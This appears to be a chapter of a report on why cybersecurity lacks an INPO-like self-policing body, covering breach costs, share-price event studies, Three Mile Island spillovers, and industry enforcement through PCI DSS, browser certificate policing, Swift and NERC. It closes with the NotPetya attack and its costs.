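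The size of the increase is uncertain. Three years earlier, Cyentia's *IRIS 2022* (2022) put the typical loss at $266,000 and reported that losses had not increased in 20 years. Attacks may have become more expensive, but such a sharp reversal in one firm's estimates is probably due in part to changes in its data or methods.

In all the datasets, a few incidents account for much of the losses. In Cyentia's 2022 edition, the costliest 5 per cent of incidents each cost at least $52 million, almost 200 times the typical loss, and the largest cost $12 billion. Insurance claims show the same pattern. Insurance Journal (2024) reported that companies with revenues of $2 billion or more made only 2 per cent of 10,464 claims for incidents between 2019 and 2023, but had 51 per cent of the costs. Their claims cost about 50 times as much on average as those of other companies. A newer collection in Verizon's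 *2026 Breach Impact Study* (2026) has 69,683 claims, and insurers had recorded a payment on only 38,181 of them.

This distribution makes it hard for managers to learn from experience, because most companies that suffer an incident lose little money and can easily dismiss another company's disaster as bad luck. In Cyentia's 2022 data, smaller businesses suffered 89 per cent of the losses that exceeded a tenth of the victim's annual revenue. The large companies that could best afford to found an institute seldom faced a loss on that scale.

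Direct costs may also understate what a breach does to a company's reputation. To estimate the full effect, researchers look at share prices in what they call an event study. They first measure how a company's shares normally move with the market, then subtract the return they would have expected from the return that shareholders actually received:

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

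Here β is how strongly the shares respond to the market, and α is their usual return when the market does not move. Suppose α is zero and β is 0.5. If the market rises by 1 per cent on the day a company discloses a breach, its shares should rise by 0.5 per cent. If they fall by 1 per cent instead, the abnormal return is −1.5 per cent. Adding up the abnormal returns over several days gives the total effect of the news.

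*Risk management, firm reputation, and the impact of successful cyberattacks* (Kamiya, Kang and colleagues, 2021) applied this method to American companies. It covered 307 attacks on 224 companies between 2005 and 2017 in which outsiders broke in and obtained personal information, and tested share prices for 165 of them. The companies' shares fell by an average of 0.84 per cent over three days. The average fall was 1.09 per cent for the 118 attacks that took financial information, such as card numbers, and there was no clear fall for the other 47.

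For 21 attacks with known costs, expenses such as investigations and legal penalties came to only about 7 per cent of the lost market value. But Kamiya and colleagues chose these cases from attacks after which the company's shares had fallen, so the average attack does less damage than these did.

The researchers also compared companies that had lost financial information with similar companies in the same industry, over the three years before and after each attack. The victims' credit ratings fell by about a third of a notch, and their boards became 19 percentage points more likely to monitor risk across the company. Romanosky's remark was therefore too sweeping, since a serious breach can change how a company is run. But only the victims made these changes, and a board can improve its own oversight without caring about other companies' security.

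### Other utilities after Three Mile Island

INPO's founders acted on the belief that one utility's accident would hurt the others. Robert Bowen, Richard Castanias and Lane Daley tested this against share prices in *Intra-Industry Effects of the Accident at Three Mile Island* (1983). Five weeks after the accident, shares in the 83 utilities they studied were worth an average of 4 per cent less than expected, according to Aktar (2005), in *A Comparison of the Effects of the Chernobyl and Three Mile Island*. The shortfall was 6.6 per cent for utilities with at least a fifth of their capacity in nuclear power, and 6.9 per cent for those with reactors from Babcock & Wilcox, which had built the one at Three Mile Island.

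Joanne Hill and Thomas Schneeweis compared 34 nuclear utilities with 30 others in the same year, using monthly share prices. The nuclear utilities had significant losses in the month of the accident and the month after, while the others' losses were too small to distinguish from chance (Ferstl, Utz and Wimmer, *The Effect of the Japan 2011 Disaster on Nuclear and Alternative Energy*, 2012). The accident evidently hurt investors' view of nuclear power more than their view of electric utilities in general.

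Aktar later repeated the test on 88 utilities and found an average fall of 0.99 per cent over four days. The fall was about half a percentage point larger for each additional ten percentage points of nuclear capacity. Utilities already in trouble with the NRC lost about 2.6 percentage points more than otherwise similar companies, which suggests that investors expected stricter regulation and thought it would hurt the weakest operators most.

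Chen, Linke and Zumwalt (1983), in *An Event-Time Analysis of the Three Mile Island Nuclear Accident*, disagreed. They studied weekly share returns at 17 utilities that ran their own nuclear plants and 28 with no nuclear power, for 60 weeks on either side of the accident. The ordinary event-study method showed a severe loss only at General Public Utilities, the plant's owner. A second method, which allowed for changes in how risky the shares were, showed no significant loss even there. *More on the Impact of the Three Mile Island Nuclear Accident*, a later version of the paper, challenged Bowen and his co-authors' method.

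The objection has some merit, because estimates of abnormal returns depend on the assumption that a share's usual relation to the market still holds after the event. But the owner of Three Mile Island told its shareholders in May 1979 that it faced bankruptcy without government help. A test that cannot detect a loss at that company is unlikely to detect a fall of 4 to 7 per cent at others. Three studies with different samples found larger losses at utilities with more nuclear power, and together they are more convincing.

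Some of the harm also doesn't show up in share prices. *Optimal Response to Shift in Regulatory Regime* (Rust and Rothwell, 1995) treats the Three Mile Island accident as having permanently intensified NRC regulation. State commissions also became more likely to stop utilities from passing operating costs on to customers. Every other nuclear utility thus faced lasting costs from the accident.

The Fukushima accident of 2011 is further evidence that the political response matters, because it seems to have hurt foreign companies most where investors expected the government there to act. Shares in Japanese nuclear utilities fell abnormally for weeks. The accident also affected French and German utilities during the first week, and within three days the German government said it would reconsider nuclear power. Ferstl and colleagues could not confirm any abnormal loss among American utilities.

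### Rivals after a data breach

A breach can lower the share prices of the victim's competitors if investors conclude that the whole industry is vulnerable, or raise them if investors expect customers to leave the victim for its rivals. EventStudyTools' *Competitive Dynamics*, a guide to this research, calls the first effect contagion and the second a competitive effect. A change in a rival's share price shows only the net result of the two.

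Kamiya and colleagues found stronger contagion. Shares in the victims' competitors fell by an average of 0.37 per cent over three days and 0.92 per cent over eleven. The median fall over three days was only 0.17 per cent, so a minority of attacks produced much of the effect. Rivals did worse when attackers took financial information from a company in the finance industry. They did better when the victim had already suffered an attack that year and the industry was highly competitive, perhaps because customers were by then ready to switch.

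Two other studies disagree about whether competitors gain from a breach. *Financial Impact of Information Security Breaches on Breached Firms* compared data theft, data corruption, website defacement and attacks that make a service unavailable. It found contagion for some of these and no sign that competitors gained. *Information security breaches and IT security investments* examined 118 breaches between 2010 and 2017 and found that competitors did gain. It also looked at 98 announcements of new security spending and found that these, too, raised competitors' shares.

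The studies may disagree because of which incidents they included and which companies they counted as rivals. A change over time probably doesn't explain the difference, since the 118 breaches fall within the period that Kamiya and colleagues studied. If competitors gain from a breach, they have a financial reason to leave a careless company alone. And if a company's spending on security also benefits its competitors, each company has a reason to let the others spend first.

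In 1979 American nuclear utilities generally served their own territories, so a frightened customer in Pennsylvania could not switch to a safer operator. A bank or retailer, by contrast, can win customers from a rival that has lost their data. Most companies, unlike the utilities, also had little reason to fear that a competitor's breach would bring new security rules.

Competitors lost 0.37 per cent in the three days around a breach, while all utilities lost 0.99 per cent in the four days after Three Mile Island, a smaller difference than one might expect. But the second figure includes many utilities without nuclear plants, and the losses of nuclear utilities grew over the following weeks. Breaches seem to cause competitors some loss on average, but it is smaller and less consistent than the loss other utilities suffered from the nuclear accident.

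### What share prices can and cannot show

An event study can show whether investors thought one company's accident had made others less valuable, but not why. A fall in a competitor's shares might reflect damage to a shared reputation, an expected new law, or the discovery that the competitor has the same weakness. The method also covers only companies with publicly traded shares and does not measure customers' losses.

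Share-price reactions are also harder to interpret when breaches are frequent, because prices respond to surprises. Investors who expect several breaches in an industry every year will already pay less for its shares, so the next breach may barely change the price. The total cost can therefore be large even if the reaction to each breach is small. Small reactions may still weaken the case for collective action, since no single fall gives executives a reason to call a meeting.

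Share prices also do not show what executives were thinking. The utilities founded INPO four years before the studies by Bowen and by Hill and their co-authors appeared, so the estimates support the utilities' fears but did not cause them.

### When joint inspection pays: an illustration

A simple calculation with hypothetical figures shows how large the spillover loss must be before companies gain from inspecting one another.

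In a hypothetical industry, eleven firms of equal size each have a 2 per cent chance of a serious accident in any year. An accident costs the firm that has it $100 million and costs each of the other ten a spillover loss, *s*. Joint inspection would cut every firm's chance of an accident to 1 per cent and cost each firm $2 million a year. For comparison, INPO's budget in 2010 came to about $1.5 million per site.

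Each firm benefits in two ways. It is less likely to have an accident itself, and it is less likely to suffer from one at any of the ten others:

yearly saving per firm = 1% × ($100 million + 10 × *s*)

Inspection pays when this saving exceeds $2 million. That happens when *s*, the spillover loss to each rival, is above $10 million, a tenth of the victim's own loss.

| Effect of one accident on each rival | Expected yearly loss per firm without inspection | Yearly saving from inspection | Saving minus the $2 million cost |
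|---|---|---|---|
| Gains $5 million | $1 million | $0.5 million | −$1.5 million |
| No effect | $2 million | $1 million | −$1 million |
| Loses $10 million | $4 million | $2 million | 0 |
| Loses $30 million | $8 million | $4 million | +$2 million |

Kamiya and colleagues found that competitors' average three-day loss was 44 per cent of the victim's in percentage terms, well above the one-tenth in the example. This does not establish that data breaches already justify joint inspection by this measure, because real competitors differ in size. Part of their loss may also reflect investors' new estimate of the competitors' own chance of a breach, which the example already counts separately.

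The result depends even more on how well inspection works. If inspection reduced the chance of an accident only from 2 per cent to 1.8 per cent, each rival's spillover loss would have to reach $90 million before joint inspection paid for itself. Anderson gave a reason why inspection might work poorly. An attacker who spends 1,000 hours a year testing a program with a million obscure bugs might find just one, but a defender who spent 10 million hours testing would probably have missed that one. Inspectors would do better against ordinary neglect, such as the uninstalled fix that let intruders into Mitre in 1988. No one has run an INPO for cybersecurity, so its effect on the number of breaches is unknown.

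Even a large spillover loss does not make firms cooperate. In the example, the only firm paying for inspection would spend $2 million to save itself $1 million, however much its rivals gained. A firm would also want to leave once the others had joined. Suppose the spillover loss is $30 million and one of the eleven members leaves. It saves its $2 million fee, but its higher risk of an accident costs it $1 million a year, so it comes out $1 million ahead. The same risk costs the ten remaining members a total of $3 million a year. They can keep the firm in only if leaving carries a penalty of more than $1 million a year. The nuclear utilities had such a penalty in NEIL's insurance terms.

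## Payment cards, web certificates and bank messaging: where firms enforced their own rules, 2004–2024

Some companies can impose serious penalties on others for weak computer security. Card networks can bar a shop from taking payment cards. The makers of the main browsers can stop trusting a company that vouches for websites, which ends that line of its business. Each is a gatekeeper, meaning a company or body that controls access to something firms need and can shut out those that break its rules. Their record is evidence against the claim that cybersecurity cannot police itself, although they work differently from INPO.

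### Payment cards

When a thief uses a stolen card number, the cardholder usually pays nothing and the bank that issued the card absorbs most of the loss. The shop whose computers leaked the number may lose very little. The card networks therefore had reason to make shops more careful. In December 2004 Visa, MasterCard and the other major networks combined their separate security programmes into the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard, known as PCI. Schneier (2005), in *CardSystems Exposes 40 Million Identities*, thought the networks were protecting their brands, which one careless company could damage by exposing millions of cardholders to fraud.

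The standard covers every business that stores, processes or transmits card data. For example, a shop may not keep the full contents of a card's magnetic stripe after a sale. In most places the law does not require compliance. According to the insurer Beazley, the card networks instead bind banks to the standard by contract, and the banks do the same with the shops they serve. Large merchants must bring in an approved assessor every year, while smaller ones certify themselves. A business that breaks the rules risks fines, charges for the fraud that follows a breach, and exclusion from the networks.

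The card networks first excluded a company in a major case in 2005. MasterCard and several banks had noticed a small pattern of fraud and traced it to CardSystems Solutions, an Atlanta payment processor, where someone had planted a program that exported card data. According to testimony in the House Committee on Financial Services' *Credit Card Data Processing* (2005), the break-in exposed about 40 million accounts, and the intruders took data on at least 200,000 of them. CardSystems had passed a security certification but had been keeping magnetic-stripe data against the networks' rules.

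Visa and American Express announced just before the House hearing that they would drop CardSystems, and one member of Congress suspected that the hearing had prompted them. MasterCard gave the company until the end of August to fix its problems. CardSystems' chief executive told Congress that the company's future was grim (Mark, 2005, *CardSystems May Close Doors*). Another company bought it that December. Representative Rick Renzi of Arizona, where CardSystems had more than 100 employees, warned that destroying a company that had cooperated with investigators would teach others to hide their breaches.

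CardSystems was also easy to drop, since it handled less than 1 per cent of American Express's transactions. Visa was more lenient in 2009, after break-ins at RBS WorldPay and Heartland Payment Systems, one of the country's largest processors. Visa removed both from its public list of compliant companies until they could show they complied again, but did not penalise shops that kept using them.

By then, people already disagreed about whether PCI made shops safer. In the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Do the Payment Card Industry Data Standards Reduce Cybercrime?* (2009), Visa testified that about 90 per cent of large American merchants had passed their assessments, after it had offered $20 million in incentive payments and threatened fines. But the committee had found that the grocery chain Hannaford received its PCI certificate on 28 February 2008, while intruders were still in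 its network and one day after it learned that criminals were using card numbers stolen from there.

Visa replied that, to its knowledge, no company in full compliance had ever suffered a breach. This claim is hard to test, because investigators look for gaps after a break-in and usually find one in a large network. The head of the council that the card networks had set up to manage the standard admitted that a company could pass and then fall out of compliance almost immediately, for example by installing a software fix late. If so, a yearly certificate gives a shop's customers little assurance about the rest of the year.

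Park and Hastings (2025), in *Weak Enforcement and Low Compliance in PCI DSS*, cite newer and worse figures from Verizon's surveys. The share of organisations in full compliance fell from 43.4 per cent in 2020 to 32.4 per cent in 2022 and 14.3 per cent in 2023, though they attribute the 2023 drop to companies preparing for a new version of the standard. Visa's 2009 figure covered a different group of companies, so comparing it with Verizon's does not establish a long decline, but the surveys show that many companies break the rules and continue to take cards.

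Park and Hastings blame the way the networks enforce the standard. Industry sources put the fines at $5,000 to $100,000 a month, which a large retailer can easily afford. The merchant's own bank usually monitors compliance, and a bank that punishes a merchant may lose that merchant's business. Anderson had described the same weakness in product testing, where vendors chose the laboratories that tested their products.

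Merchants complained instead that the networks made rules for everyone except themselves. The largest merchants could spend up to $18 million a year on compliance, and the chief information officer of Michaels, a craft-store chain, told Congress that the rules reflected the card companies' point of view. Constantine Cannon (2009), a law firm critical of the networks, called the system a "privatization of law enforcement" without the accountability of government. Meanwhile, American cards still relied on magnetic stripes, which are easy to copy. Britain had moved to chip cards, and losses on one group of transactions there fell by two thirds between 2004 and 2007. Merchants could not make the networks and banks do the same in the United States, because no one oversaw the companies that set the rules.

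### Web certificates

A person who types in a bank's web address needs some assurance that the site that appears belongs to the bank, and a certificate provides it. Chromium's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) explains that a certificate ties a website's name to a public key, which the browser uses to encrypt what it sends to the site. Companies called certificate authorities issue certificates after checking that the applicant controls the name. Every browser relies on a list of trusted authorities and shows a warning if a site's certificate comes from anyone else.

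*Tracking Certificate Misissuance in the Wild*, by Kumar, Wang and colleagues, reports that in 2013 more than 400 organisations could issue certificates that browsers would accept. Almost any of them could issue one for almost any website, whether or not the owner had asked. The security of the whole system therefore depended on the least careful issuer, just as the city in Anderson and Moore's example depends on the family that guards its stretch of the wall least well.

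In 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority that also issued certificates for the Dutch government. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012) reconstructed the break-in for the Dutch interior ministry. The intruder got into DigiNotar's web servers on 17 June, reached the certificate-issuing machines on 1 July, and created the first false certificate on 10 July. DigiNotar noticed on 19 July. It cancelled the false certificates it knew of, hired a security firm and believed it had contained the problem.

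DigiNotar had missed a false certificate for google.com. For weeks, someone used it to pose as Google and intercept the traffic of about 300,000 people, almost all in Iran, possibly including their passwords and email. The false certificate became public on 28 August. Investigators identified 531 false certificates but could not be sure they had found them all, because DigiNotar had kept its logs on servers the intruder controlled.

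Within days Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, permanently removed DigiNotar from its list. Mozilla's *DigiNotar Removal Follow Up* (2011) gave three reasons: DigiNotar had known about false certificates for six weeks without telling Mozilla, nobody knew how many existed, and attackers were already using them. Comodo, another authority, had issued false certificates earlier that year but kept its place on the list. Mozilla said that Comodo, unlike DigiNotar, had contained the problem and reported it at once.

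The Dutch government asked Mozilla to keep trusting the certificates DigiNotar issued for official websites, and Mozilla agreed. The government withdrew its request after auditing the company. IEEE Spectrum's *DigiNotar Certificate Authority Breach Crashes e-Government in the Netherlands* reported that Google and Microsoft also dropped DigiNotar, which put its certificate operation out of business.

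One reader commented on Mozilla's announcement, complaining that Mozilla had acted as "judge, jury and executioner" and harmed DigiNotar's innocent customers. Daniel Veditz replied for Mozilla that no certificate authority had a right to be included in its products and that users who disagreed could choose another browser. That answer is fair for one browser but weaker when all the main browser makers act together. Google also now runs its own certificate authority, so it helps judge its competitors.

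Written rules and public records have since made these judgements less arbitrary. The CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary group of certificate authorities and browser makers, adopted its Baseline Requirements for certificates in 2011, and the browser makers enforce them. In 2013 Google began Certificate Transparency, which records certificates in public logs that nobody can alter without detection. Website owners can search the logs for certificates they never requested. Stark, Sleevi and colleagues explain in *Does Certificate Transparency Break the Web?* that logging spread gradually because browsers could not demand it from every site at once without making many sites unreachable. Google announced in 2017 that Chrome would require logging.

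These public records helped outsiders catch a much larger company than DigiNotar. In January 2017 someone posted on a public Mozilla discussion list about suspicious certificates from Symantec, which owned VeriSign and other well-known brands. Tom's Hardware's *Google To Distrust Symantec Certificates* reported that Google's count of improperly issued certificates grew from 127 to 30,000, a figure Symantec rejected. According to Google's *Chrome’s Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017), Symantec had let other organisations issue certificates without proper oversight and had known about their security deficiencies for some time.

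Symantec was too big to remove overnight. Kumar and colleagues found that certificates in the names of Symantec and its subsidiary GeoTrust made up almost 8 per cent of all valid certificates in July 2017. After long public debate, Google chose to withdraw trust in stages and finish in October 2018, which gave websites more than a year to switch. Symantec sold its certificate business to a competitor, DigiCert, instead of rebuilding it.

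Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) announced that Chrome would reject any certificate Entrust issued after 11 November, though older ones would work until they expired. It cited six years of compliance failures and broken promises to improve, rather than a break-in. Entrust's *Thoughts on the Google Chrome Announcement* (2024) replied that the company had misread the Forum's rules and made further errors while trying to correct the mistake, but that none of these errors affected security. Google acted before anyone had shown harm to users, whereas Peach Bottom ran for more than a year after INPO gave it the lowest grade. In 2025 Google dropped two more authorities, Chunghwa Telecom of Taiwan and Netlock of Hungary.

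The evidence of improvement is stronger for web certificates than for payment cards. Kumar and colleagues wrote a program that tests certificates against 220 technical rules. It found errors in 12.4 per cent of certificates issued in 2012 and 0.02 per cent of those issued in 2017. Much of this fall came from a few very large authorities that rarely make mistakes. One of them, Let's Encrypt, had 37 million valid certificates, 13 of them with errors. But the number of faulty certificates also fell, from about 287,000 to 23,000, while the total number of certificates rose more than fortyfold, so the error rate did not fall only because new authorities issued many correct certificates.

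In the study, nearly half of the organisations still made errors in at least a tenth of their certificates. Most were small authorities that attracted little discussion. Among large authorities, high error rates were associated with removal by browsers. The program also checks only whether a certificate has the correct form, not whether the authority verified the applicant or has an intruder in its network.

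Browser makers police certificates in public, whereas INPO argues that inspectors need secrecy. Writing in 2011 about SSL, the technology that used the certificates, Mozilla said that its integrity "cannot be maintained in secrecy". Browser makers debate certificate authorities' failures on public mailing lists. Authorities still report their failures, partly because Comodo reported its breach and survived, while DigiNotar concealed its breach and collapsed. Openness may suit certificates better than reactors, because anyone can examine a certificate, but INPO's inspectors rely on what a plant's staff choose to tell them.

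### Bank messaging

Banks send one another payment instructions through Swift, a cooperative they own. In February 2016, thieves who had broken into the computers of Bangladesh Bank, the country's central bank, sent false instructions to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, where Bangladesh Bank held an account. They stole $81 million in what PwC's *SWIFT Customer Security Programme* calls the biggest bank heist in history.

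The thieves had not broken into Swift's own network. But a bank acts on a Swift message because it believes the message comes from the named sender, so weak security at one bank made everyone's messages less reliable. Swift responded with its Customer Security Programme, which set compulsory security controls for about 11,000 customers. KPMG's *Cybersecurity assurance and the SWIFT Customer Security Programme* (2019) counted 19 mandatory controls and 10 advisory ones.

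At first, banks assessed themselves, and every user had to state each year whether it met Swift's mandatory controls. In 2019 Swift began asking selected users for an outside assessment, and from 2021 it required all users to have an independent one. But Swift's *Helping customers strengthen their cyber defences* allows a bank's own audit, risk or compliance staff to do this assessment, whereas INPO does not let a utility's employees inspect their own plant.

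A bank that wants to join Swift must complete its statement before it can connect, according to Deloitte's *SWIFT Customer Security Program* (2023). For existing users, much of the pressure comes from other banks. Swift's *CSP Update 2021* (2020) describes a system through which a bank can ask to see another's statement, and a bank that is not satisfied can refuse to deal with the other. This is closer to INPO than anything in the card or certificate business because the banks judge one another, although many banks on the network own no share in it. There is no well-known case of Swift disconnecting a bank for failing the controls, so it is unclear how strictly Swift would use that power.

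Little public evidence exists on whether the programme prevents thefts. PwC notes that attacks on Swift's customers have continued, but without figures for failed attempts, this does not show that the controls are useless. Bangladesh Bank's own record is discouraging. Bonik Barta's *Bangladesh Bank moves to tighten SWIFT security with AML tools* reported that KPMG's Bangladeshi firm inspected the bank's Swift server years after the theft and made 15 observations. The bank had not reviewed the risks to its Swift system and had no plan for restoring the previous system after a failure. It corrected several faults on the auditors' advice.

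### Electricity

The American electricity industry is a mixed case, because it writes its own rules and the law makes them binding. Utilities founded what is now the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) in 1968, three years after a large blackout in the Northeast. Its standards were voluntary for almost four decades.

On 14 August 2003 several power lines in Ohio sagged into overgrown trees and shut down. A software fault had disabled the alarms at the local utility, FirstEnergy, so its operators did not notice the problem growing. The failure spread as far as New York and Ontario. American and Canadian investigators found that FirstEnergy had violated NERC's standards, and they urged governments to make the standards compulsory. Congress did so in 2005.

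Utilities still vote on each draft standard. The federal energy regulator can approve it, send it back or order NERC to address a neglected subject, but it does not write the text. Fines can exceed $1 million a day for each violation. In 2019 NERC fined one utility, which it did not name publicly, $10 million for 127 violations of the cybersecurity standards.

The cybersecurity standards of 2008 at first had a large loophole, because each company decided which of its facilities were critical and therefore subject to the rules. In 2009 NERC's security chief wrote to the industry that fewer than a third of the companies in a survey had identified even one critical facility. NERC later replaced the companies' judgement with fixed criteria. It is hard to say what the rules have prevented, because cyberattacks that cause blackouts are rare everywhere.

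The electricity industry shows that interdependence does not guarantee good behaviour. Utilities on a shared grid can black one another out, which is a more direct harm than damage to one another's reputations. Before the 2003 blackout, they had a joint body and written standards, but no penalty for a member that let trees grow into its power lines. Congress created a system of audits and fines after that blackout, which was not caused by a cyberattack, and the industry could then use the same system for compulsory cybersecurity rules.

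### Gatekeepers and equals

INPO's members inspect one another, and each of them suffers if another has an accident. Card networks and browser makers instead police firms that depend on them. They can do this even if those firms do not care about one another's security, as long as they themselves have enough to lose from bad security and can withhold something the firms need.

The eleven hypothetical firms from the earlier calculation show the difference. Suppose an accident at one firm does no harm to the other ten. Inspection then saves each firm $1 million a year and costs it $2 million, so no firm wants it. Now add a gatekeeper that loses an amount *g* whenever any of the eleven has an accident. Inspection cuts the expected number of accidents in the industry from 0.22 to 0.11 a year:

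gatekeeper's yearly saving = 0.11 × *g*

If *g* is $10 million, the gatekeeper saves $1.1 million a year, but it makes the firms pay for their own inspections, which leaves them $11 million worse off in total. Unless customers' losses also count, the gatekeeper and the firms as a group come out ahead only if *g* is above $100 million. A gatekeeper can therefore get firms inspected when equals would never arrange it, but it may also require inspections that cost more than they are worth. Merchants made roughly this complaint about PCI in 2009.

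The threat of exclusion works best against a firm that others can easily replace. A website can get a certificate from another authority within days, which is why browser makers could remove even Symantec, given time. A card network that barred a national supermarket chain would lose the chain's sales and anger its own cardholders, so it fines or negotiates with such companies. This probably explains much of the difference in results between certificates and cards.

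Gatekeepers also protect only what concerns them. PCI covers card data, and Swift's controls cover the equipment that connects a bank to Swift. A retailer can satisfy the card networks and still lose its employees' records, or close its shops because of ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's data until it pays. INPO inspects the whole plant and arranges help for a weak one, whereas the browser makers' main remedy is to make a failing certificate authority's customers switch to another.

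### Is cybersecurity an industry?

On one view, it makes no sense to ask why cybersecurity has no INPO, because no group of companies could have founded one. Nuclear power is a single industry, but cybersecurity is a concern in every industry. A hospital, a pipeline and a clothing shop all use computers, but they have different equipment and regulators, and few people trust their hospital less because a shop lost its customers' card numbers.

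The objection is right about cybersecurity as a whole. But safety is also a property of every industry, and nobody expects one institute to inspect reactors, aircraft and chemical plants. INPO covers safety in one industry, so its proper counterpart would cover cybersecurity in one industry, or in one group of firms that depend on a common system. The firms should do similar enough work that an employee of one can judge another, and a failure at one should be able to hurt the rest. Certificate authorities, the banks on Swift and electric utilities fit this description. Merchants that take cards fit it less well because they have little else in common.

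By this measure, cybersecurity has done better than the lack of a national institute suggests. Each of these groups has common rules and some way of checking compliance, and certificate authorities face a sanction at least as severe as any INPO can impose. But the objection doesn't explain why many other industries that could have set up their own institutes did not. Pipeline companies, for example, do similar work with similar equipment, but they had no body through which they inspected one another's computer security.

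Software makers are the strongest evidence that the problem is more than one of definition. They are clearly an industry, they know how to examine one another's work, and a flaw in one company's product can open thousands of customers to attack. Yet they have formed only voluntary bodies. Their customers bear most of the losses, and no gatekeeper has power over the largest of them.

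## NotPetya and the insurance disputes that followed, 2017–2023

The small Ukrainian software company Intellect Service made M.E.Doc, a program that about 80 per cent of the country's businesses used to pay their taxes (Steinberg, Stepan and Neary, *NotPetya*, Columbia University case study, 2021). In the spring of 2017, hackers got into the company's systems using an employee's stolen password and a server that nobody had updated in four years. They hid a backdoor in M.E.Doc's updates, which customers' computers then installed. On 27 June they used it to release NotPetya, malware that made the data on infected computers unreadable. This was a supply-chain attack, which reaches many victims through software or a service they all use.

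NotPetya spread by itself inside a company's network in two ways. The first used a flaw in Windows that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had known about for five years and kept secret. In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the agency's tool for exploiting the flaw. Microsoft had already released a fix for newer versions of Windows, but many companies had not installed it, even after the WannaCry ransomware used the same flaw in May. The second was to collect passwords from an infected machine's memory and use them to log in to other computers, including those with the fix, so a single unpatched computer could endanger the whole network.

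NotPetya displayed a ransom demand, and some victims paid within hours, but the attackers had no way to restore the data. The malware infected about 10,000 machines at the pharmaceutical company Merck within 90 seconds and more than 40,000 in the end, according to the New Jersey Appellate Division's *Merck & Co., Inc. v. ACE American Insurance Company* (2023). Merck could not fill orders for some products, including vaccines.

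At the Danish shipping company Maersk, 17 of 76 port terminals stopped working and customers could not book shipments. Maersk had backups of most of its servers, but the roughly 150 machines that controlled who could use which system relied on one another as backups. NotPetya wiped all but one of them, a machine in Ghana that a power cut had disconnected before the attack. The office's internet connection was too slow to send the data, so an employee carried it to Nigeria and a colleague flew with it to Britain. Maersk rebuilt 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers in ten days.

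Heritage Valley, a hospital group in Pennsylvania, lost its cardiology, radiology and surgery systems to NotPetya for about a week, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged in Connection with Worldwide Deployment* (2020). The New Jersey judges noted that there was no evidence that NotPetya had injured or killed anyone.

### What it cost

The usual estimate of NotPetya's total damage is $10 billion. It comes from a White House assessment that Tom Bossert, President Donald Trump's former homeland security adviser, confirmed to Wired in 2018. The White House had publicly said only "billions of dollars", and it did not explain how it had reached a total.

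Other estimates are no more reliable. *Rewriting History* (Johansmeyer, 2026), a survey of 24 large cyber incidents, found figures for NotPetya ranging from $3 billion to $57 billion. One estimate of $8 billion came from an offhand remark Johansmeyer himself had made at a conference. He accepted $10 billion as the most credible figure, mainly because of its source.

The losses that companies reported are better documented. Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva (2020), in *Pirates without Borders*, collected them from company filings and press reports for eight listed companies outside Ukraine and Russia:

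| Company | Main business | Reported loss |
|---|---|---|
| Merck | Medicines | $670 million |
| FedEx | Parcel delivery | $400 million |
| Maersk | Shipping | $300 million |
| Mondelez | Snacks | $180 million |
| Reckitt Benckiser | Household goods | $117 million |
| Nuance | Dictation software | $92 million |
| Beiersdorf | Skin care | $43 million |
| WPP | Advertising | $15 million |

These losses add up to $1.8 billion, but the list is incomplete. The French building-materials company Saint-Gobain lost another $384 million, and Maersk's security chief said that two American companies, which he did not name, had suffered more than Maersk (Dark Reading, *Maersk CISO Says NotPeyta Devastated Several Unnamed US Firms*). Ukraine had the most victims. Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018) reports that the security company ESET put Ukraine's share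 of the damage at 80 per cent, though ESET may have been counting infected computers rather than money.

The White House called NotPetya the costliest cyberattack in history, which is plausible but unproven. Johansmeyer lists higher figures for several older outbreaks, including $38 billion for the MyDoom worm of 2004. Most of these figures depend on mi2g, a security firm that published no method and that critics accused of spreading fear.

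Crosignani and colleagues also estimated what the attack cost the customers of the eight companies. They compared each of 233 customers with similar firms in the same country and industry that did not buy from a company NotPetya had hit. After the attack, the customers' annual operating profit fell by 1.3 per cent of their assets relative to the other firms, which is about a quarter of a typical firm's profit. The researchers put the customers' total loss at $7.3 billion, four times what the eight companies had lost. The margin of error is wide, since the data are consistent with a fall of anywhere from about 0.1 to 2.5 per cent of assets.

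Customers with few alternative suppliers bore most of the loss. Customers with at least five suppliers in the affected industry had no drop in profit. The eight companies' suppliers had no clear loss, nor did their customers' customers. Many affected customers borrowed more from their banks to get through the disruption. Afterwards, they were more likely than similar firms to find a new supplier in the same industry and to stop buying from the one NotPetya had hit.

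The Three Mile Island accident had harmed other nuclear utilities. NotPetya's losses beyond the companies it infected fell mainly on those companies' customers, who could protect themselves by switching suppliers.

### Blaming Russia

On 15 February 2018 the British government blamed the Russian military for NotPetya. Within hours the White House did the same, calling the attack "reckless and indiscriminate" and promising "international consequences". In October 2020 American prosecutors charged six officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. The US attorney in Pittsburgh said the officers' crimes had "real victims who suffered real harm". The Justice Department's announcement described that harm at length but did not discuss the victims' security.

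Unlike Three Mile Island, NotPetya left the public with an obvious foreign attacker to blame. No American commission investigated why malware spread through a Ukrainian tax program had been able to stop vaccine production in the United States.

The victims also had little in common beyond doing business in Ukraine, so they had no shared reputation to protect and no obvious group of chief executives who could call a meeting.

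Treating the companies as victims was partly fair. M.E.Doc's updates came from a supplier they had reason to trust, and Ukrainian law required businesses to file taxes with software of this kind. Even a careful company could have had a computer infected in its Ukrainian office, but how far the malware spread from there depended much more on the company.

Weak security at Maersk made it easy for NotPetya to spread. Some of the company's servers ran Windows 2000, which Microsoft no longer supported. IT executives had warned about outdated systems, missing patches and a network with too few internal barriers. Maersk had planned and budgeted for a redesign of its network security, but the work did not count towards the IT executives' bonuses, and it never began. As a result, an infection that entered through one computer in Odesa reached ports around the world.

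WPP, by contrast, lost only $15 million, which Crosignani and colleagues attribute to its systems not being fully connected to one another. One company's experience is weak evidence, but it fits what happened at Maersk. It is less clear that companies should be blamed for not installing Microsoft's fix, because NotPetya could also spread to machines that had it. Many companies reportedly delay such fixes because they fear disrupting their other software.

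Maersk's own staff had already found its weaknesses, so inspectors from another shipping line could have found them too. A body like INPO could also have pressed senior management to pay for fixing them. At the Peach Bottom nuclear plant, too, people knew what was wrong long before anyone with enough power acted.

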